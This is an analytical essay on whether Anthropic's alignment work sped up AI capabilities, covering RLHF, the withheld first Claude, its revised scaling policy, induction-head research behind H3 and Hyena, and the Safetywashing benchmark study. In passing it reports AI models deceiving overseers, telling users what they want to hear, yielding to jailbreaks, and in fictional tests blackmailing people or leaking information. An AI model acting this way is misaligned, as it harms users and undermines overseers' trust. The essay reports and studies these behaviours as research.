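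All three papers reported progress on alignment, and at least two also advanced capabilities by Anthropic's own standards. In one essay, Anthropic defines capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, and a training method that raises scores on nearly every test fits that definition. The company also names Constitutional AI there, along with models that write code, as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research, because it reduces the need for human feedback. Anthropic still published these methods, classing them as "alignment capabilities", separate from the capabilities research it kept to itself. Its policy of not publishing capabilities research therefore held back less than a reader might assume.

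### Whether Anthropic created what it set out to align

Ngo's main complaint about these papers is that nobody had a general-purpose assistant that needed aligning. Askell and colleagues wrote that researchers once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because general and highly capable AI systems "were not available for investigation," but that large language models had removed that excuse. Ngo calls it "ironic to the point of absurdity" to describe building the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as tackling alignment directly. In his view, the researchers invented a product so that they could make it helpful, honest and harmless.

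He also objects to what they meant by harmless. In *What just happened?* he writes that the 2022 paper's main examples of harm involve gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy" and opinions on gay marriage. He sees this as political control under the name of safety, and says a less charitable name for the resulting field would be "brand safety". The political charge is a separate dispute, but the commercial point matters here because a company that wants to sell an assistant needs it to avoid embarrassing its customers, whether or not the same training will help control far more capable systems.

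Anthropic answered the general form of this objection in 2023 by arguing that RLHF had been real safety research despite its economic value. It said that Constitutional AI and its work on debate and automated testing for harmful behaviour would have been impossible without RLHF. Alignment methods also have to be tested on models that can do the relevant task. To find out whether a model will give honest advice, for example, a researcher needs one that can give advice.

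The word "invented" also overstates what Anthropic did in 2021. Its first assistant was mostly an existing kind of language model with a prompt in front, and anyone with access to GPT-3 could have written a similar prompt. OpenAI was developing InstructGPT at about the same time. Anthropic contributed more to capabilities through the training methods it developed and published than through the idea of an assistant.

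So the reply is a good defence of building an assistant to experiment on, but not of selling it or publishing the recipe for training it. Anthropic kept Claude in-house for most of a year, which showed that a laboratory can study an assistant without selling it.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core views on AI safety*. Perrigo dates the decision to that summer, when the company had about 50 employees, and says Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. Amodei gave the same reason on a February 2026 podcast quoted by NDTV, saying he and his colleagues had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" in the same interview, according to Tech Newsday's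 *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

There is good evidence that the assistant existed. Bai, Jones and colleagues described one in detail in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT, when Anthropic could not have known that the early date would later make it look good. In a June 2026 article on the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, reprinted by Inside Retail, Reuters cited four people familiar with the matter who said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022.

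The motive is harder to confirm, because every account of it comes from Anthropic. The company has given the same explanation since March 2023, which counts in its favour. But a start-up with 50 employees may also have had practical reasons to wait, such as having too few computers to serve many users.

The Reuters account also makes it harder to say whether waiting helped. OpenAI had several assistant projects under way, and its officials had at one point considered launching a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023. When Sam Altman heard the rumours about Anthropic, he told employees to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible, and they released ChatGPT about two weeks later. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reported the two-week deadline within months of the launch, so that detail does not depend on what people remembered in 2026. The claim that Claude caused the rush still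 relies on the four unnamed people.

If they are right, Anthropic influenced the start of the boom simply by having a chatbot. Its options in 2022 then look roughly like this:

| Anthropic's choice | Likely launch of the first hugely popular chatbot |
|---|---|
| Build no chatbot | March 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Build one and hold it back (what it did) | 30 November 2022 |
| Build one and release it at once | About the end of August 2022 |

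Anthropic delayed the boom by about 13 weeks by holding Claude back instead of releasing it. The boom still came about 15 weeks earlier than it would have if Anthropic had had no chatbot, because the company built Claude and let word of it get out. If the boom doubled the speed of AI progress, each week's change in its starting date moved later milestones by half a week. On that assumption, holding Claude back delayed those milestones by about six and a half weeks compared with releasing it, while building it and letting word get out brought them forward by about seven and a half compared with having no chatbot.

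Both figures are upper estimates. OpenAI had only considered a March 2023 release, and John Schulman was already working on a chat interface there, so ChatGPT might have come out early even without any rumour. An unknown start-up might also have attracted far less attention than OpenAI. Still, the comparison helps separate Anthropic's decision not to release Claude, for which it deserves credit, from the pressure that a secret but rumoured competitor put on OpenAI, for which it bears some responsibility.

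Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Anthropic cooperated by delaying but OpenAI did not, and Perrigo estimated that this probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But the delay gave Anthropic more time for safety research before a race began. During that time it did much of the work behind *Constitutional AI*, which it published two weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

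### From holding back to leading

By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to let customers use Claude. Anthropic explained that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller", which suggests that Claude was still somewhat better than any publicly available model. *Core views on AI safety* commits the company to being "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which leaves it a lot of discretion. The document contains no promise never to release a model ahead of competitors' best, though some people in the field believed Anthropic had made one.

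A year later, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Amodei told Perrigo that it had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion each in 2024, and on that trend the next generation would cost about $10 billion. A company has to raise this much money from customers or from investors who expect it to attract customers.

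The two companies also responded to each other's progress. According to Reuters, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its own tool, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever one of them releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

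Anthropic put its annualized revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's AI newsletter that by August 2026 the company was on course for $65 billion a year. The figures below come from its October 2026 share prospectus and a November update, as reported by *The AI Landscape* (2026), Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

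| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion |

OpenAI disputes how Anthropic counts its revenue. Anthropic includes everything that customers pay through partners such as Amazon and Google, although it passes part of the money on to them. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI thinks this overstates revenue by billions of dollars. The growth is enormous by either method, and it attracted investors. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) says this put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's for the first time.

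Selling a leading model also helps other developers directly. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. That share of the first nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how much of this came from competitors, but competitors could not train on the answers of a model that Anthropic kept in-house.

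### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's main safeguard against the pressure of this competition was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had developed strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped that competitors would feel pressure to do the same and that governments would eventually make such rules binding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, which is some of the best evidence that a careful company at the frontier can change what others do.

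The pledge was voluntary, however. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, warned Perrigo in 2024 that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive." Anthropic later rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the same week that news outlets reported Amodei's remarks about holding Claude back.

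A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while an equally strong competitor continues, dangerous models arrive at nearly the same time, and less careful people build them. A company with a long lead can stop without this happening. The 2022 decision fits the new rule quite well, since Amodei describes it on the podcast as a "one-time overhang", when Anthropic had enough of an edge to wait.

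If several companies follow the rule, two that are level with each other will both continue, even if both lack adequate safeguards and would prefer to stop. Competition in the industry is usually close, so a company that may pause only when it is well ahead will rarely pause at all. The original pledge mattered because it applied when stopping would hurt the company.

### How free Anthropic is to fall behind

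Amodei has since argued publicly for going slower. In an essay of 12 September 2026, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. His team at OpenAI probably brought models like GPT-3 forward by about as much, though losing a year in 2020 may have mattered less to safety research than gaining one would now.

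Two months later, on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading, and the company raised $81.3 billion. Moran reports that SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, but that its total reached $85.7 billion after its underwriters took up their option on extra shares. In a message that day, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," and promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it takes to be confident that the systems are safe.

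The company's new shareholders cannot force him to break that promise. The seven co-founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board may legally weigh a public mission against profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not one focused on AI safety. He also notes that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. In practice, then, the founders, who say they worry about AI, would mostly decide whether the company falls behind.

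Financial commitments limit them more than votes do. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and the buildings and equipment it requires. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. About half the total is due by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. In signing these contracts, Anthropic is counting on years of rapid growth.

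But Anthropic could pay for a pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it stood to receive about $79 billion from the share sale and $26 billion from a private sale to other companies. The total of roughly $237 billion would cover about two years of its average commitments even if it earned nothing, though salaries and other costs would shorten this. It would also keep earning revenue by selling its existing models. In the third quarter, its revenue nearly covered its operating costs, leaving an operating loss of $567 million.

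The same quarter gives a rough idea of how falling slightly behind affects revenue. Mowshowitz describes a bad period for Anthropic, in which users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's newest one. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in three months, after growing by about 145% in the previous three. Restrictions on how customer data is kept also affected the quarter, as perhaps did the summer holidays. A year without a new model would also hurt far more than a few disappointing ones. Still, customers did not immediately leave for the strongest competitor.

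Anthropic therefore seems able to fall behind for a year or so, but is choosing not to unless its rivals slow down too. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other labs don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He adds that the company's central business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In 2026 Anthropic has paused some higher-risk training, but only for weeks.

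The history of Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI suggests that competitors would slow down, though not stop, if Anthropic paused alone. Anthropic's reason for not pausing first is that they would carry on regardless. But OpenAI appears to have rushed out ChatGPT because of a rumour about Claude, and it strengthened Codex after Claude Code succeeded, so it would probably feel less hurry if Anthropic slowed down. The effect might be small because Google and the Chinese laboratories would still be competing, but an estimate of what a lone pause would achieve should not assume that it is zero.

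## Interpretability research and the design of new model architectures

While some of Anthropic's researchers were training its first assistants, a team under Chris Olah studied how language models compute their answers. Such interpretability research matters for safety because a model's behaviour may not reveal what it is doing internally. Dario Amodei argues that training could produce models that deceive people, and that developers need to see inside models much more clearly to find out whether it has.

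Within a year of one of the best-known papers from Anthropic's interpretability team, academic researchers had used its findings to help design a competitor to the Transformer. Interpretability can therefore contribute to capabilities, even though it aims at understanding rather than performance and so looks like a good candidate for safety work that avoids advancing them. In *What just happened?*, even Richard Ngo, who dismisses most of Anthropic's early alignment research, calls the team's work scientifically valuable.

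### Induction heads

That paper is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). In-context learning means picking up patterns from the prompt alone, as GPT-3 did.

A Transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text, it predicts B when A comes up again. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer:

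1. The earlier head marks each token with the one before it, so "sat" carries the mark "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a token marked "cat", finds "sat" and raises its probability.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, but it can produce wrong predictions. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models that had just formed induction heads got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

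Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower each model's loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump.

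The team then altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models more than 50,000 times, and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not run removal experiments on their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. The jump might also mark when layers learn to work together, which could allow other mechanisms to form at the same time. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) still call induction heads particularly important in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, and show that, in a simplified Transformer, the time they take to form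 grows with the square of the context length.

### How recall tests shaped H3

Attention is expensive on long texts because each head compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. A state space model avoids this by reading the tokens in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i$$

Here *u* is the incoming token, *x* is the state, *A* determines what carries over from the old state, and *B* determines how the new token enters the state. By 2022, state space models did well on audio but did worse than Transformers on language.

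Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests to find out why. In the induction-head test, a model reads a string of random tokens containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must recall which token followed it before. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". The table also gives each design's perplexity on web text. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

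| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the text. They built H3 to supply both:

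$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three versions of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying them element by element. Suppose the text contains "a 3". The shift memory holds the last few tokens, so it still holds "a" when "3" arrives. The inner multiplication detects the pair and passes "3" to the diagonal memory, which can keep it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases "3". The shift memory has much the same function as the earlier head in Olsson's circuit.

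So interpretability research did influence the design. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for the idea that such tests capture most in-context learning, although Olsson and colleagues offered this only as a hypothesis. But Fu and colleagues take associative recall from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and that test might have led them to a similar design without Anthropic's work. The tests were also imperfect guides to performance on real text, where Gated State Spaces did better than S4D despite doing worse on both tests.

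H3's best results came from a hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers. Its perplexity was 19.6, one point better than the Transformer's. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8. Adding the attention layers to both models cut H3's lead over Gated State Spaces from three points to 0.2, so those layers supplied most of what the recall tests had shown to be missing.

The hybrids continued to perform well at larger sizes. At 2.7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an openly available Transformer. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. That speed comes from the state space design, which is older than the research on induction heads.

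### Hyena and its compute saving

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped design H3, went further in *Hyena Hierarchy* and removed attention completely. Hyena alternates multiplications like H3's with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the whole preceding text. Poli and colleagues cite Olsson's paper as part of the evidence that language models use only a small portion of what attention can do, which was a reason to look for a replacement that needed less compute.

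The Hyena researchers made the recall tests harder, with longer texts and more possible tokens, and used them to choose among types of convolution. On texts of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right answer 97.2% of the time, while four other designs without full attention scored below 3%. The designs ranked in the same order on these tests as on the Pile, which surprised the researchers.

A Hyena model with 355 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens of text, nearly matched a GPT-style Transformer (perplexity 9.2 against 9.1) with 18% less compute. Hyena was about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on short ones.

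Hyena's compute saving would shrink in bigger models. It comes from skipping the comparisons between tokens, which take up roughly *L*/(6*D* + *L*) of a Transformer's arithmetic, where *L* is the length of the text in tokens and *D* is the width of the network. For a model 1,024 wide that reads 2,048 tokens, that share is 25%, and Hyena's own operations offset part of the saving. For GPT-3, which was 12,288 wide, the share is under 3% at the same length. The saving would become large again only on much longer texts. At 64,000 tokens, the comparisons would take nearly half of GPT-3's arithmetic.

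### What became of the two designs

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the Transformer, but both had successors. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, published Mamba, a state space model that builds on H3's layout. They again used an induction-head test. IBM's Granite 4.0 language models, released in October 2025, include versions with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. Hyena's successors have done best outside ordinary language, notably in Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, whose sequences are extremely long.

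Such hybrids keep attention layers because a state of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily long text word for word. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites a 2024 paper reporting that Transformers are better at copying. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these models use ideas from H3.

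### The dispute over publication

Some safety researchers' alarm about H3 helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in 2023. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the exact computations inside a network. They mention two capabilities papers, evidently H3 and Hyena, whose researchers confirmed that the induction-head work was a core motivation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a later post about H3, quotes the Hyena team as saying that Hyena "would not have been possible" without inspiration from such research. People tend to be generous in acknowledgements, so this is weak evidence that nobody would have built Hyena otherwise.

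Hobbhahn and Chan value publication because alignment probably needs many people who build on and correct each other's work. Outsiders can check only what they can read, and newcomers without the right connections never see privately shared documents. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-heads paper, wants a large field that includes academics, even those who are excited about capabilities. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that he was "pretty opposed" to secrecy and that worrying about indirectly speeding up capabilities was too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile.

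Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, which can be used to argue both for and against publishing interpretability research. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant argued that because of this imbalance, publishing must help interpretability more in relative terms. But it also means that most readers of a widely circulated paper want to build stronger models. Another commenter, James Payor, thought that Anthropic's work on Transformers was great but that publishing it had probably been harmful, and he gave Hyena as an example.

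A researcher named Lucius argued that interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far is not reassuring. He thinks the effect has been small because interpretability is still very bad, and that the understanding needed for alignment would let people write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who could do that could probably also design much better models. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to interpret make them perform worse. Both can be right, since Casper is describing existing methods and Lucius is describing a level of understanding that nobody has reached.

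As a compromise, Hobbhahn and Chan suggest sharing findings with high capabilities potential among a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They advise particular caution with fundamental insights and very little with findings such as another example of a known circuit. Their rule would have been hard to apply to the discovery of induction heads, which was a fundamental insight into how Transformers work but which many outside researchers have since tested and extended.

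A commenter quotes the writer 1a3orn, who thinks of interpretability as a set of tools that improve when thousands of programmers use them. 1a3orn would therefore accept openness making capabilities arrive six months early if, five years on, everyone could look into their models fairly easily and did so.

### How large the gain has been

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". This research includes work on attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first in a text) that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team compared about 30 ways of adding gates to a model's layers. The best one nearly eliminated attention sinks and raised scores on MMLU, an exam-style test, by up to about two percentage points. The gain is useful, but the team found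 the gate largely by trying variants, and much of the analysis explained why it worked.

Chan has seen other papers credit interpretability for advances, but he wrote in reply to the case study that, as far as he knew, none had contributed to state-of-the-art models. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* also doubts that interpretability has made a major difference to capabilities, and warns against treating a paper that introduces a technique as proof that the technique is good. Another participant in the case-study discussion replied that interpretability has improved alignment just as little. Nanda also thought it had done fairly little for either. Its small effect on capabilities would be easier to excuse if its benefit to alignment had been large in 2023.

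Hyena's compute saving gives a rough upper limit for its effect on training. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a saving of 18% equals about nine weeks of ordinary progress, and a saving of 3%, as at GPT-3's size, equals about ten days. Hyena would have had this much effect only if every laboratory had adopted it at once and nobody else would have found anything similar, and even then only part of the credit would belong to interpretability.

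So the externality looks small for training on texts of ordinary length. It could be larger for models that process very long texts, where hybrids save the most, but nobody has measured how much the work on induction heads sped up the development of those hybrids.

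## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general ability

The evidence on RLHF and induction heads comes from individual histories and citations. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities across many fields at once. They examined whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models on safety, are simply the most capable ones. If so, a company can train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

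### How the researchers measured the overlap

They used 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. The method has three steps:

1. Score every model on 12 capability benchmarks, which include school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Rescale the scores so that each benchmark has the same average and spread.
2. Combine the 12 scores into one capabilities score by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most.
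3. Score the models on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculate how closely their order matches their order by capabilities score.

A single score can summarize 12 tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. That was largely true here, since the capabilities score explained 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation:

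$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The following example uses five invented models and two invented safety tests, one of truthfulness and one of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

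| Model | Capabilities score | True answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 30% | 55% |
| B | −2 | 45% | 90% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| D | 2 | 60% | 35% |
| E | 4 | 70% | 80% |

On the truthfulness test, only B and C are out of order, by one rank each. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test, counting from the bottom, the models rank second, fifth, third, first and fourth. The squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 0.

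The developer of model A could expect a much better truthfulness score just from building a more capable model. That alone could not be expected to make the model resist more jailbreaks, because D is more capable than A and resists fewer of them. Something other than general ability makes B and E hard to trick, perhaps how their developers trained them to refuse.

### Which tests tracked ability

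The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 0.82, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
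|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI (questions that fooled older models) | 0.82 |
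| Adversarial robustness | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

(The calibration figures use accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style test, in place of the capabilities score.)

Chatbot Arena measures human preferences by having users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, which usually comes from the more capable model. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a model needs to know the facts to do well.

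Whether a calibration benchmark also rewards accuracy can depend on its formula. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers at a given confidence. That second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. The RMS calibration error omits this term, so it is zero for both models.

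Scores on tests of what a model knows tended to rise with general ability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often did not. A benchmark on recognising right and wrong had a correlation of 0.82 with ability, but more capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (a correlation of −0.67). The researchers advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with ability rather than relying on this distinction.

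WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and it counts wrong answers as safe. This scoring almost guarantees a strong negative correlation between general ability and measured safety. The correlation is still a useful reminder that the same increase in ability can make a model both more truthful and more dangerous.

The study also cites Google DeepMind's use of the bias test BBQ as an example of safetywashing. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Others supply the information and serve only as a comparison. Scores on the comparison questions had a correlation of 0.77 with general ability, yet the company has reported them as a safety result.

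### Why a high correlation is not a capabilities externality

A high correlation between capability and a safety score means that more capable models tend to do better on the safety test, but research aimed at the test may not make models more capable. For example, a team could train a model to stop repeating popular myths, which would raise its truthfulness score without improving its mathematics. To find a capabilities externality, researchers have to test a model's abilities before and after applying a safety method, as Anthropic did with RLHF in 2022.

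A safety benchmark's low correlation with general ability also doesn't rule out that work on it will advance capabilities as a side effect. Interpretability work on induction heads helped inspire new architectures, but *Safetywashing* does not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmark. Methods for resisting jailbreaks could also have other uses.

The study is least convincing on scalable oversight. It counts GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions, as oversight benchmarks and finds that scores on both correlate closely with general ability (0.78 and 0.89). But researchers use such questions to test whether a person can get correct answers with help from a stronger AI system. A model's score when it answers alone is weak evidence of whether that help works.

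The researchers conclude that safety teams should concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow and leave the rest to scaling. This is sensible advice for choosing a project, but a safety property that improves with scale is still worth having. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the improvement. If the five models had given true answers 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but scaling would be a very slow way to make models truthful. The researchers therefore also looked at how steeply scores rose with ability. Their advice has another drawback for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, because it relies on continued scaling to solve the remaining problems.

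Their harshest conclusion, that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research", goes beyond the data, because much of that theory concerns future systems for which no benchmark exists.

The sample was also small. With 26 independent models, two unrelated scores would have a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 in 95% of samples. Eight of the 26 were different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5, so the real range is wider. The correlations for truthfulness and hazardous knowledge are far outside this range, but those for bias and jailbreaks are hard to distinguish from zero.

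In the study's appendix, resistance to jailbreaks written by people had a correlation of −0.79 with general ability among base models, so more capable models tended to be easier to misuse. Among chat models, the correlation was only −0.31. Fine-tuning, which for many chat models includes training to refuse harmful requests, seems to have removed much of the link.

### Newer models

All the models in the main analysis date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Several narrower studies have tested parts of the argument.

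The idea of a single capabilities score still holds up. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. Safety scores fit a single factor less well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained only 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. One factor should have explained more of the variation if these benchmarks mostly measured general ability.

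Newer tests of behaviour also seem to be fairly independent of ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether models state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This result supports the advice in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* to aim for honesty instead of truthfulness.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ability. It measures ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which *Safetywashing* had treated as a measure of alignment. Similarly, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA, previously treated as a safety benchmark, as a test of general knowledge.

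Wang and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2024 study, testing up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. On one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. Scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when unsafe and harmless records were weighted equally, but 0.16 when only harmless records counted. The correlation for harmless records had been 0.85 across the first nine models tested, which shows how unreliable small samples are. In an exploratory test using fictional scenarios, more capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak information.

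The finding that half of safety benchmarks track general ability therefore describes a particular set of tests and models. The newer results support the warning about truthfulness and suggest that researchers have become better at designing tests that models can't pass through general ability alone.

### The alignment tax

A safety method's effect on ability also influences whether companies will use it. The alignment tax is the extra expense or lost performance that comes with making a system aligned. If it is high, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. Alignment researchers long expected the tax to be substantial, but in September 2024 the company AE Studio argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that some methods make systems both more aligned and more capable.

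Its main example is RLHF, which leading laboratories adopted because it made their models more useful, whether or not they cared about alignment. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the tax turned negative at about 10 billion parameters. Frontier models are now much larger, so the tax on this kind of training is probably negative in most cases.

Commenters on the post raised three objections:

- RLHF combines training to help with training to refuse. One commenter argued that a model trained only to help would probably be more capable still, so refusal has a positive tax.
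- A company could have spent the same money on improving capabilities directly. If that would have improved the product more, the company still pays a tax.
- Alignment work can make today's products more useful while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI.

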